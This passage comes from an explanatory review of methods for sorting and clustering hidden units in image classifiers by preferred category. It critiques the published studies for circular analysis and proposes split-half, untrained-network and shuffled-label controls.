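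This arrangement is better than sorting by label for finding units that respond alike, including units that respond to two categories. One of the researchers used CNNVis on networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. The standard network had an error rate of 11.33%, and a version with a quarter as many units per layer had 17.39%. In the narrow network, he found a unit in a cluster of truck units that hardly distinguished trucks from automobiles because its means for the two were similar. A label would have shown only the category with the slightly higher mean.

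Another researcher's network had got stuck in training. The grids showed clusters of units whose means were zero for every category, and the share of such units grew towards the output. He traced this to mostly negative weights, which kept the inputs to the ReLU units below zero. After he added a step to normalise those inputs, the network trained to an error rate of 9.43%. Both examples come from people who helped to design CNNVis, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether another arrangement would have worked as well. The second case needed only the grid of means, though, because rows of zeros are easy to see in any order.

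### Clustering units by their weights

Labels, colours and CNNVis all depend on category means. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) instead groups units by how strongly they are connected, without using images or category labels. This arrangement is the better one for finding parts of a network that might work separately from the rest.

In a fully connected network, they treated every pixel, hidden unit and output as a point and joined points in adjacent layers with a connection as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them. They then divided the points into 12 groups, which could span several layers, and scored the division by its normalised cut:

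n-cut = the sum over groups of (strength of connections leaving the group / total connection strength of the group's units)

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group. A low value means the groups are well separated.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for a network of this size, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The algorithm builds a matrix from the connection strengths and takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups. Each eigenvector has one entry per unit, so together they give every unit k coordinates. The algorithm then groups units whose coordinates are close.

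Any network with some large and some small weights can be divided into groups to some degree. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies whose individual weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Unlike reordering the units, which keeps every connection intact and leaves the n-cut unchanged, shuffling individual weights changes which units are strongly connected and destroys what the network has learned.

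The networks were digit classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units, pruned after training by setting 90% of their weights to zero. All five networks trained without additional constraints had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies, but the difference was small, with an average of 8.88 against 9.18. In the trained networks, about 74% of a group's connection strength led out of the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the share was 70%, again compared with 77%. The groups are therefore unlikely to be an accident, but they are far from separate modules.

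The result also depended on the network and the settings. None of the five pruned networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. The same was true of the pruned small convolutional networks trained on digits, and of every fully connected network when Filan and colleagues used two groups instead of 12. But six large networks trained on photographs each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

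Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that failed to learn 60,000 of these images were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised them and were more clustered than every shuffled copy. Learning therefore seems to produce the groups, but the groups don't have to correspond to anything recognisable in the images, because both the pixels and the labels were random.

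*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) later tested what such groups do. It grouped units by their weights or by the correlations between their activations, and found groups that mattered for performance and responded to shared features of the input. According to Filan's *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), the researchers compared each group within a layer with 19 random sets of the same number of units from that layer. Removing a group was disproportionately likely to reduce accuracy more than removing a random set, and it was easier to find inputs that activated all of a group's units together. But the groups didn't seem to specialise in particular output categories.

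This suggests that grouping a layer by its weights will usually not reproduce the blocks that come from sorting by label. The evidence is indirect because Filan measured the effects of removing and activating whole groups, not how many units in each group shared a preferred category. One could test this directly by labelling the units in each group and checking whether their labels agree more often than those in random sets of the same size.

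## What did reordered networks look like?

The fullest picture of a classifier sorted by preferred category comes from Pardo and colleagues, who reordered all twelve hidden layers of their digit classifier. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, but did not reorder its layers.

### A bright column for each digit

Pardo and colleagues drew the sorted network ten times, once per digit, and coloured each unit by its expected activation for that digit. In every drawing, a bright column runs through the layers where the units for that digit are, so the column's position changes with the digit. They describe this column as a funnel that gradually turns the image into an answer.

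Their text mixes what the drawings show with guesses about why, so it helps to separate the two:

| What the drawings show | What Pardo and colleagues infer |
|---|---|
| Each digit has roughly the same number of units | MNIST has similar numbers of images of each digit, so the network gives each a similar share of its units |
| Each digit has its own column of strong activity | The network has a common activation pattern for every category |
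| The columns overlap a little | Dropout may cause the overlap |
| Some units near the bright column have strongly negative activations | Part of the network is dedicated to being inhibited |
| Many more units are close to zero | These units are unrelated to the digit |
| A scattered set is weakly active for all digits | These units probably have more than one role |

ELU units pass negative values forward, so an inhibited unit at −0.95 may affect the answer about as much as a unit at +1. Which units are inhibited depends on the input digit, and the same unit can be bright for a 7 and dark for a 3. Every unit in the block for 3 has its highest expected activation for threes, so the units that threes push far below zero will mostly belong to other digits.

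Pardo and colleagues scaled the brightness of each layer separately in these ten drawings, so a weak pattern in one layer can look as bright as a strong pattern in another. A column that looks equally bright from the first layer to the last might be much weaker at one end.

### Misread digits

The drawings of single images are better evidence in one respect, because they show actual activations instead of averages that have passed through the autoencoder. Pardo and colleagues show 40 of these drawings and discuss two mistakes. In one, the network classified a 4 as a 2. The activity was weak throughout, and the autoencoder placed it between the typical fours and the typical twos. In the other, the network classified a 6 as a 4, and the columns for 6 and 4 were both bright. The column for 4 was brighter, possibly because of the position and small size of the 6's loop.

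At 96.57% accuracy, the network misread 343 test images, so two examples can't establish how often a mistake activates two columns. One could easily find out by adding up the activity in each block for every misread image and checking whether the two most active blocks belong to the correct digit and the network's wrong answer.

Pardo and colleagues did test a related claim on all the test images. They trained another network to estimate the classifier's error from the two numbers in the autoencoder's bottleneck. The estimated error was on average two to three orders of magnitude higher for misclassified digits than for correctly classified ones. This supports the idea that mistakes come with unusual activity, although it doesn't involve the sorted blocks. The separation was less clear for the photographs, which the classifier got right only 76.2% of the time. Many cats and dogs produced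 activity typical of the other animal, and the estimator rated some of these mistakes as correct.

### What the experiment left out

Pardo and colleagues write that the columns prove, "at least empirically", that every category has a common activation pattern, which is too strong a claim for what they did. They don't report how many units were assigned to each digit, so "more or less uniform" could mean 18 to 22 of the 200 units in each layer per digit, or a much wider range. Random labels would also give roughly equal groups.

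They reordered the network from only one training run. They trained a second copy of the classifier on noisy digits for another experiment, and sorting that copy would have shown whether the groups were the same size in both. They didn't sort an untrained network for comparison. They didn't switch off any of the groups either, so the drawings can't show whether the network needs the units in the column for 3 to recognise a 3.

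### Unequal groups in three convolutional networks

In a larger experiment the following year, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues found groups of very different sizes (*Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, 2020). They trained three copies of one convolutional design, each on a different collection of small greyscale images: MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST (ten kinds of handwritten Japanese character) and Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing). Accuracy was 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2%, respectively.

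Each network had three convolutional layers of 64 filters, then two fully connected layers of 512 ReLU units. Meyes and colleagues recorded every activation for 9,984 test images and used UMAP, a common method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to place units with similar activity close together on a map. The map differs from a reordered layer because a unit's place depends on its whole pattern of activity and units from all layers appear together. But the researchers coloured the map by category, using the selectivity index, so readers can still compare group sizes.

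On the clothing network's map, more than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for pullovers. The counts also differed greatly among the other categories. Some units in early layers were already selective for one category. This surprised the researchers because early convolutional layers usually respond to features that many categories share.

The units most selective for a category weren't always the most active when the network was given an image from that category. This can happen because the selectivity index depends on the relative difference in activity, not on how active a unit is. A unit with a mean activity of 0.1 for trousers and 0 for everything else has an index of 1, while a unit with a mean of 5 for trousers and 4 for everything else has an index of 0.11. The comparison between selectivity and activity is also rough, because Meyes and colleagues measured activity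 on a single example image and selectivity on the whole test set.

### Switching units off

Meyes and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation. In the first, they switched off a random half of the units in one layer, repeated this 100 times with different halves, and averaged the change in accuracy for each category. Smaller ablations had made little difference. In the digit network, accuracy fell most for sevens and least for threes. In one ablation of the first layer of the Japanese character network, accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for one character and by 0.4 for another.

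Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network either uses more of its units for 7 than for 3 or represents 3 more redundantly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't test the labels, because a random half of a layer contains units with every label.

The second kind comes closer. They switched off one unit at a time, or one whole filter in the convolutional layers, and computed

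effect selectivity = (Δmax − Δrest) / (Δmax + Δrest)

where Δmax is the largest change in accuracy for any category and Δrest is the average change for the others. This is the selectivity index with changes in accuracy in place of mean activations. Since accuracy can rise as well as fall, the formula has the same trouble with mixed signs that the index has with ELU units, and Meyes and colleagues rescaled the positive and negative values separately.

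In the clothing network, almost three times as many units had their most selective effect on trousers as on pullovers. Removing any unit in the trouser group lowered accuracy on trousers, but removing a few in the pullover group improved accuracy on pullovers. The map coloured by ablation effect didn't match the map coloured by selectivity. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure is enough to describe a unit's role.

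They also looked for a reason why some categories have more units than others. One candidate was how easy a category is to separate from the rest, which they measured on a map of the raw images, as the share of an image's six nearest neighbours that belong to the same category. Here are their correlations, with p-values in brackets:

| Correlation across the ten categories | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
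|---|---|---|---|
| Original error rate and change in accuracy after ablation | 0.26 (0.47) | 0.60 (0.07) | 0.48 (0.16) |
| Number of most selective units and separability | 0.28 (0.44) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.61 (0.06) |
| Number of units with the most selective ablation effect and separability | −0.31 (0.38) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.68 (0.03) |

Each correlation is based on only ten data points, a limitation that Meyes and colleagues acknowledge. Only one of the nine correlations has a p-value below 0.05. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 37% chance of getting at least one such result. The clothing network provides only weak evidence that distinctive categories get more units.

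### Why did one experiment find equal groups and the other not?

Pardo and colleagues explain their equal groups by the balance of the training data. But balanced data can't be enough to make the groups equal, because Fashion-MNIST has exactly 6,000 training images in each category and its groups were still very unequal. MNIST is less balanced, with 6,742 ones and 5,421 fives.

The clothing categories may affect the group sizes. Pullovers, coats and shirts look alike, so a unit that responds to a torso with long sleeves could have almost the same mean for all three, and small differences would then divide such units among the three labels. No other category looks much like trousers. Digits are perhaps more evenly distinct. Comparing the two digit networks would be a check on this, but Meyes and colleagues give no ratio of group sizes for theirs.

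The way they counted units could also explain a lot. Their total of 17,280 units per network makes sense only if every position in a convolutional feature map counts as a separate unit. After pooling, which shrinks each map, the first layer has 64 maps of 14 by 14 positions, the second has 64 of 7 by 7, and the third has 64 of 3 by 3. That gives 12,544 + 3,136 + 576 positions, and the two fully connected layers add 1,024 units. (Meyes and colleagues themselves speak of 25 neurons per filter, which doesn't fit the total and may refer to the 5 by 5 weights in a filter.)

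By this count, 73% of the units are in the first layer, and a single first-layer filter counts as 196 units. The labels of those 196 units aren't independent. A filter that responds to bright areas will be active wherever the garment is, so the label at each position may depend mainly on which kind of clothing tends to cover that part of the frame. The trouser group could be large because trousers have an unusual outline. If each filter counted once, as in most research on category preferences, the network would have 192 filters and 1,024 fully connected units, and the group sizes might be quite different.

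The labels also come from different calculations. Meyes and colleagues used plain averages over images, whereas Pardo and colleagues decoded one average point per digit from a two-dimensional bottleneck. The decoder can affect group sizes. If it were linear, a digit whose average point lay in the middle of the others could never have the highest decoded value for any unit, so its group would be empty. The real decoder is nonlinear, but the layout of the ten points may still have influenced how many units each digit got.

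The networks also differed in depth and activation function, and one was fully connected while the other was convolutional, so the two experiments can't show which difference matters. Training both designs on both collections, several times each, and publishing the ten counts for every layer could settle much of this.

### Following units through training

Neither experiment shows how the groups form. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) introduced M-PHATE, a method that follows every hidden unit through training. Their example was a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) to 96% accuracy on images outside the training set.

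After each epoch, M-PHATE records every unit's activations for the same sample of images. It subtracts the unit's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that only the pattern across images counts and the unit's arbitrary scale drops out. It then treats each unit at each epoch as a separate point, and links the points according to how far apart their patterns are:

- For two units in the same epoch, the link is exp(−(distance / σ)^α), where σ adapts to how crowded the unit's neighbourhood is.
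- For the same unit in two epochs, the link is exp(−(distance / ε)²), with one ε for the whole network.
- For two different units in different epochs, the link is 0.

A drawing method called PHATE then arranges all the points in two dimensions so that strongly linked points are near each other. This network has 57,600 points, one for each of its 192 units at each of 300 epochs.

Gigante and colleagues coloured each point by the digit that activates the unit most. Early in training, the units moved in large steps and were barely grouped by digit. Later the steps got smaller, and units with the same preferred digit began to gather. Units from different layers often ended up in the same place, so a digit's group can extend through several layers, as it does in the columns of the reordered network.

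This adds something to the reordered drawings because M-PHATE places units without using the digit labels, so sorting can't have put the units for 3 together. But the colours and positions both come from the same network's activations, and two units that respond almost identically will nearly always share a label. Gigante and colleagues also give no figure for how well the groups match the digits. Like any flat drawing of such data, the map also distorts distances. On average, only 26% of a unit's ten nearest neighbours in the same epoch were still among its ten nearest on the map. That was the best result among the methods they compared, but neighbouring dots may still represent units that behave rather differently.

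Pardo and colleagues used dropout in their classifier and suspected that it made the columns overlap. Gigante and colleagues trained a wider digit network in eight ways and measured how far the units spread out on the map. The spread was largest with dropout, at 382, and second largest with a penalty on large weights, at 141. It was 0.42 in a network that had to memorise random labels. They suggest that dropout makes units more varied by keeping them from all receiving the same training signal. This doesn't confirm Pardo and colleagues' guess, because units can be varied without responding to several digits, and neither group compared the category labels of networks that differed only in dropout.

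A unit's preferred category can change if training continues on something else. Gigante and colleagues trained networks on five pairs of digits in turn and compared how the units clustered before and after each switch, using a score where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When a network had to choose among all ten digits without being told which pair the digit came from, the score was 0.63 with one standard training method and 0.47 with another. The second network also performed worse at the end. Labels computed before such a switch may therefore be out of date after it. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

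### Class pathways

The idea that each category has its own route through a network predates the reordered drawings. In *Understanding the Feedforward Artificial Neural Network Model* (2017), Dai, Tan and Zhan called these routes class pathways and compared them to water flowing through pipes of different widths. Unlike Pardo's columns, the pathways are computed from the weights alone, without images.

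The calculation runs backwards from an output. To find the pathway for 3, each unit in the last hidden layer gets a value equal to its weight to the output for 3, and negative values become zero. Each unit in the layer before gets the sum of its weights to those units, multiplied by their values:

value of unit i = the sum over next-layer units j of (weight from i to j × value of j)

Negative results again become zero, and the calculation continues towards the input. If a unit has a weight of 0.4 to one unit with a value of 0.5 and no other connections, its own value is 0.2. All the units with positive values form the pathway. A unit can belong to several pathways, with a different value in each, rather than being forced into one group. But the calculation also ignores biases and assumes that all the units in the pathway are active, which may not happen with real images.

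Dai and colleagues tested whether categories with similar pathways are easier to confuse. They computed the Euclidean distance between every pair of pathways in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 600 units, then tested the classifier on 70,000 images, including noisy copies. It misclassified 1,954 of the 70,000. In 81% of these errors, the output was one of the four digits whose pathways were closest to the correct digit's. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the share would be 44%.

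That result depends heavily on the choice of four closest digits. The two most common mistakes were 504 ones read as 8 and 228 sevens read as 3, and in both cases the wrong answer was the fourth-closest digit. In the published figures, 38% of mistakes fell among the three closest digits, barely above the 33% expected from an even spread. Distance also can't explain why the network read 504 ones as 8 but no eights as 1, because the distance is the same in both directions.

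Dai and colleagues also removed the units with the lowest total value across all ten pathways. The error rate hardly changed until they had removed about 50 units from the first hidden layer or 200 from the second. They don't report the effect of removing the same number at random, so it isn't clear that the pathways helped to choose the right units.

A more recent method finds paths for single images instead. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies it to transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, and counts how often each unit appears on the paths for images of each category. At most layers, some units appear much more often than others for a given category, and the paths for similar categories contain similar sets of units. The counts give a profile for each category, as class pathways do, but they don't give each unit a single label or a new place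 in its layer.

### Other orderings since 2025

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Pardo's experiment by sorting a trained classifier's units by preferred category. Researchers still reorder hidden layers, but by other criteria. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) sorts units by spectral clustering of their incoming weights. Its network had to compute four unrelated functions of its inputs, and the sorted weights formed increasingly separate groups as the researchers strengthened a penalty during training.

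*FlowGenesis* (2026) orders units by how closely their responses to 1,000 test images correlate. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, this produced three prominent groups, with weak or negative correlations between them. The method allowed at most five clusters, so it couldn't have found one for each of the dataset's ten categories. The three groups therefore don't establish that the units divide the clothes more coarsely than the categories do.

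*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also reorders units, placing strongly coupled ones close together. It compares the result with a random order of the same units, a check that Pardo's ordering lacks. The average coupling falls with distance in the computed order and stays flat in the random one, which shows that the ordering worked. An untrained network would be a harder test, because sorting alone can create some of that decline.

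*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns each hidden unit a category before training instead of identifying one afterward. Each unit keeps its category while the weights change. Every layer has the same number of units per category, so the groups are equal in size by design.

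## How much of the pattern would sorting produce in any network?

Sorting units by preferred category produces a staircase pattern in any layer, whether or not the network has learned anything. In the drawings by Pardo and colleagues, a unit's label and brightness come from the same numbers, so a unit can't look brighter in another digit's drawing than in the one for its preferred digit, except through the separate scaling of each layer. Some of the brightness in each column is therefore guaranteed, and only the brightness beyond that is evidence of learning.

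The calculations below about sorted noise, untrained layers, group sizes and weights follow from the definitions. They are reasoning, not published measurements.

### Sorting pure noise

Suppose a unit's true mean response is the same for all ten digits. The means measured on a finite set of images still differ slightly by chance, and the unit gets the label of the digit with the highest measured mean. The largest of ten independent standard normal values averages 1.54, and the other nine average −0.17. Sorting a layer of such units by label therefore produces ten blocks with a clear diagonal, although none of the units distinguishes one digit from another.

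The size of this false preference depends on how many images go into each mean. If a unit's activation has standard deviation σ within each category, a mean over N images has a standard error of σ/√N, and the top mean will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high:

| Images per category | Standard error of each mean | Average height of the top mean above the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.49σ |
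| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.15σ |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.05σ |
| 6,000 | 0.01σ | 0.02σ |

The last two rows match the MNIST test and training sets. If a unit's mean for threes is one standard deviation above its other means, sampling noise with 1,000 images per digit explains at most about a twentieth of that gap. Noise alone can't produce strong columns in a digit network, though it could in a study with ten or twenty images per category.

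Noise can still look strong in a drawing that scales each layer separately, because a difference of 0.05σ in one layer can look as bright as a difference of 2σ in another. A significance test on the sorted means can't rule out noise either, because with 200 units the diagonal would be many standard errors above the rest of the table even in pure noise.

The table also assumes plain averages, but Pardo and colleagues decode their expected activations from an autoencoder, whose errors don't necessarily shrink as the number of images grows.

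### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier, because they also record from many cells and sort them by their responses. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues describe what goes wrong when researchers use the same data to select or sort cells and then to measure them. They name sorting, selection and weighting as the three most common causes of circularity.

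One of their simulations used almost the same procedure as sorting a hidden layer. They gave 500 imaginary recording channels random responses to four conditions, grouped the channels by the condition that produced the highest response, and plotted each group's average response. Every group seemed to have strong and highly significant tuning. This is expected because the largest of four standard normal values averages 1.03 and the other three average −0.34. With about 125 channels per group, the error bars are tiny.

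A similar issue arose in a dispute about the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area* reported that the region also contains patches highly selective for other objects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues cite a 2007 reply as an earlier treatment of the sorting problem. The reply's title is a question about whether such patches exist.

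They also show that a less obvious version can mislead badly. They used brain scans of people who judged either whether each pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first picked the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that differed between any two conditions, and then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the person's task from the test half with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they picked the voxels without using the test half, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant. The original analysis had mixed a real effect with a false one, and nobody could have told them apart from its results.

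Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of the 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. The distortion may often be small or affect only a side result, so they didn't conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

### Sorting on one half and plotting the other

The usual fix is to split the data, order the units using one half, and plot their activity from the other. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so the false diagonal disappears and only repeatable preferences remain. Real columns will also get a little weaker, because chance inflated some units' preferences in the first half.

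Neuroscientists often sort cells by the time at which they fire most. This has the same problem, because every cell has a peak somewhere. Zhang and Zador (2023) sorted cells by their peaks on even-numbered trials and plotted their mean activity on odd-numbered trials. *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events* first sorted neurons by their average activity over the whole session, which it calls standard in this kind of research. The researchers then split the data in three ways, sorting the neurons on one half and measuring how well the other half encoded time. The results were noisier but still clearly above chance.

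Split halves also measure how reliable the labels are. *Two-photon calcium imaging of the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus* divided trials at random into two groups, correlated the neurons' peak times between the groups, and repeated this 1,000 times. The equivalent for hidden units is the share that get the same label from both halves. The two labels would match about 10% of the time for units that respond equally to all ten digits, and nearly always for units that clearly prefer one digit.

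Another approach is to randomize the data to remove any real effect, then sort again. In *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum*, the researchers shifted each neuron's recorded spikes by random amounts. In the shifted data, the order of the peaks during ten-second delays no longer matched their order during five-second delays. Busch, Roussy and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory*, used a measure that doesn't depend on sorting. They recorded from monkeys that had to remember a place and calculated how much each neuron's peak time varied between trials with the same target. This variation was smaller than in shuffled data by a median of 271 milliseconds on correct trials and 71 on incorrect ones.

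For a digit classifier, the 10,000 test images are the obvious ones to divide, because the network may have memorised some of its training images. They have to be divided before any other step. If an autoencoder is used, it must be given only the first half, or it will reintroduce the error in the brain-scanning example. Each half would have about 500 images per digit, which leaves a false preference of about 0.07σ in the half used to set the labels and none, on average, in the half used to make the picture.

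### Why new images are not enough

A layer can pass this test without having learned anything. Even without a network, we could treat each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image as a unit, label it with the digit for which it is brightest on average, and sort the pixels by label. Pixels in the middle of the frame are usually dark for a 0 and bright for a 1, in new images as much as in old ones, so the sorted pixels would show a column for each digit in either half of the data.

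The same applies to the first hidden layer of an untrained network. Each unit adds up the pixels with random weights, and its average input differs between the ten digits because their average images differ. These preferences are real and repeatable, but they show only that the digits look different from each other.

The differences between a unit's category means can also be large. Suppose that differences between digits account for a fifth of the variance in a unit's input. The standard deviation of the ten category means would then be about 0.45 times the input's overall standard deviation, and the highest mean would typically be about 0.7 overall standard deviations above the average. That gap is more than ten times the effect of sampling noise with 1,000 images per digit, and more data would not reduce it.

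One can even work out how many units each category would get. Let mₖ be the average image of category k and w a unit's list of weights. The unit's mean input for category k is

w · mₖ + b

The bias b is the same for every category, so the highest mean input belongs to the category with the largest w · mₖ. Category k wins if

w · (mₖ − mⱼ) > 0 for every other category j

The weight lists that satisfy this form a cone, called the normal cone at mₖ, which contains every direction in which mₖ lies further out than the other nine average images. If the random weights are isotropic, meaning that w is equally likely to point in any direction, category k's expected share of the units equals the cone's normalised solid angle, which is the fraction of all directions that lie inside the cone.

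With three categories, the cones are easy to calculate. The three average images form a triangle, and a category at a corner with angle θ gets

share = (180° − θ) / 360°

If the triangle is equilateral, each category gets a third of the units. Suppose instead that the categories are trousers, pullovers and coats, and that the average pullover is about a third as far from the average coat as either is from the average pair of trousers. The triangle's angles are then about 20° at the trousers corner and 80° at the other two. Trousers get 44% of the units, and pullovers and coats get 28% each. If the pullovers and coats were almost identical, trousers would get half.

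The imbalance can grow with more categories. A category far from a tight cluster of nine others would still get about half the units, because a random direction is equally likely to point towards it or away from it. The other nine would share the rest. This is relevant to the large trouser group in the clothing network of Meyes and colleagues. The formula doesn't apply directly to their selectivity index or their convolutional layers, but a twofold imbalance could exist before training starts.

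The number of images in each category doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling the number of trouser photographs would give a better estimate of the average trouser image but wouldn't change the average itself. A balanced dataset is therefore no reason to expect groups of equal size in an untrained first layer.

The result is exact only for the mean input, before the activation function. ReLU and ELU both produce higher mean activations for categories whose inputs vary more, even when the mean input is the same. For example, a ReLU unit's input might always be 0 for one digit and be −1 or 1 equally often for another. Its mean input is then 0 for both digits, but its mean activation is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Differences between categories carry over into later untrained layers, though random weights may weaken or distort them.

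*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of existing knowledge. Researchers can address the first by testing on new data. For the second, they need to build the existing knowledge into a benchmark model and check whether a finding adds anything to it. An untrained network is a good benchmark for a sorted layer because its responses reflect the differences between the images but no learning.

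### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

An untrained control uses the same design, images and sorting procedure as the trained network, but keeps its random starting weights. Several controls are needed because each random start gives slightly different groups. Columns that are stronger in the trained network than in all of the controls must be at least partly due to training.

A further control is to train the network on shuffled labels. Before training, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the images, so an image of a 3 may be labelled an 8 throughout. The network can still memorise the images, but it can't learn what images of the same digit have in common. After training, the researcher labels the units by the true digits. If the columns are as strong as in a network trained on the correct labels, training on those images produces them even when the network hasn't learned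 to tell the digits apart. Sorting the units by the shuffled labels wouldn't test this. Columns might appear for the memorised images, but they would vanish for new images, whose random labels the network can't predict.

Both controls have already exposed false confidence in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recount how Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making these maps. Many methods gave nearly the same map after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones or trained the network on shuffled labels. In many cases the maps also closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network. The maps looked right because edges stand out to people as well. Sorting the pixels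 of MNIST is the same kind of check as comparing maps with an edge detector's output.

Leavitt and Morcos warn that a vivid picture can create a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. The picture of the reordered digit network could mislead in this way, because ten bright columns are what a reader would hope to find in a network that recognises ten digits. Pardo and colleagues included neither control. Dravid and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained control, which is discussed later with the question of when hidden units line up with categories.

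### How unequal would groups be by chance?

The simplest baseline for group sizes is to assign each unit one of the ten digits at random, with equal probability. For n units, the expected group size is n/10 and the standard deviation is √(n × 0.1 × 0.9). In a layer of 200 units, the expected size is 20 units per digit, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Across all 2,400 units of Pardo's network, it is 240 units per digit, with a standard deviation of 14.7.

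Any of the ten groups could be unusually large or small by chance. In a random layer of 200 units, the largest group would typically have about 27 units and the smallest about 13, so it isn't unusual for a layer to have twice as many units for one digit as for another. Across the whole network, the largest and smallest groups would typically have about 264 and 216 units, which most people would call "more or less uniform".

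Nearly equal groups would be more surprising than uneven ones. If every digit had between 18 and 22 units in a layer of 200, random labels would produce counts that even in fewer than one layer in a thousand. Such counts would suggest that something in training spreads the units evenly across the digits, and the counts for Pardo's twelve layers would be enough to check for this. A standard test adds up (count − 20)²/20 over the ten digits. With random labels, the total averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time.

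The clothing network's groups differ in size more than this baseline predicts. If the 17,280 labels were independent and equally likely, each group would have 1,728 units on average, with a standard deviation of 39, and a twofold difference between groups would be practically impossible. But positions that share a filter don't have independent labels, and the labels needn't be equally likely. A baseline measured on untrained networks of the same design would account for both problems.

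### Do the columns show paths?

Pardo and colleagues describe each digit as following a specific path through the reordered network, which suggests that units in the block for 3 pass their activity to the block for 3 in the next layer. The drawings would look much the same if they didn't. Suppose someone trained twelve separate digit classifiers, took one hidden layer from each, sorted each layer's units by label and stacked the layers. If the digits were in the same order in every layer and the groups were similar in size, the block for 3 would be in roughly the same place each time. A bright column would run from top to bottom, although no signal passes between the layers.

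To find real paths, one has to look at the weights. An obvious check is whether units with the same label in adjacent layers have positive weights between them. Unfortunately, the labelling itself produces some of these. Define the excess activity of unit i for category k as

eᵢ(k) = μᵢ(k) − the average of unit i's ten category means

If Vⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, the excess input of unit j for category k is

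the sum over i of Vⱼᵢ eᵢ(k)

A unit's excess input for threes is exactly the weighted sum of the excess activities of the units below it, because the bias cancels out. A unit labelled 3 always has positive excess activity for threes, unless all its means are equal. A unit in the upper layer is likely to be labelled 3 if its excess input is highest for threes, and that input will tend to be high if its weights from the lower units labelled 3 happen to be positive. Picking out the upper units labelled 3 therefore also selects for positive weights from the lower units labelled 3.

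The size of this effect is easy to estimate for a simple random network. Let the lower layer have 20 units for each digit, each with an excess activity of 1 for its own digit and −1/9 for every other. Draw all the weights to the next layer at random, with mean 0 and standard deviation v, and label each upper unit by its highest mean input. The upper unit then gets the label of the group whose 20 weights have the largest sum. Each sum has a standard deviation of √20 × v, so the largest of the ten averages

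1.54 × √20 × v = 6.9v

or 0.34v per weight. The average weight from any other group is −0.04v. If the weights are normally distributed, about 64% of those between units with the same label will be positive, against the 50% one might expect.

Over a layer of 200 units, the difference would be dozens of standard errors from zero. Someone who compared it with zero would conclude that the network had learned ten pathways, even though all of its weights were random. The right comparison is with the same calculation in untrained networks.

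### A fair test

A fair test of a reordered network could run as follows:

1. Train several copies of the classifier from different random starts. Prepare at least 19 untrained copies, and the same number trained on shuffled labels.
2. Divide the test images into two halves, with the same mix of digits in each.
3. Label and sort the units of every network on the first half, using plain category means.
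4. On the second half, take each unit's mean for its labelled category, subtract the average of its other nine means, and divide by its standard deviation within categories. Leave out dead units, for which that standard deviation is zero, and average the rest in each layer.
5. Record the share of units that keep their label in the second half, the ten group sizes in each layer, and the average weight between units with the same label in adjacent layers, divided by the standard deviation of all the weights between those layers.
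6. Draw every network on the same brightness scale.

Rescaling a unit or adding a constant to its activation doesn't change the measure in step 4, so the measure works for ELU as well as ReLU, and the trained network can't score higher just because its weights are larger. If a trained network were no different from 19 untrained ones, it would have a one in 20 chance of scoring highest. The same holds for the shuffled-label copies. In both comparisons, the size of the gap between the trained network's score and the others matters more than whether there is a gap.

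Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend running the complete analysis on random data. Here that means replacing all the activations with random numbers and repeating steps 3 to 5. The second half should then show no average preference, and about one unit in ten should keep its label. They add that getting the expected result on random data doesn't prove the analysis is sound.

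## Is a unit that prefers a category a detector of it?

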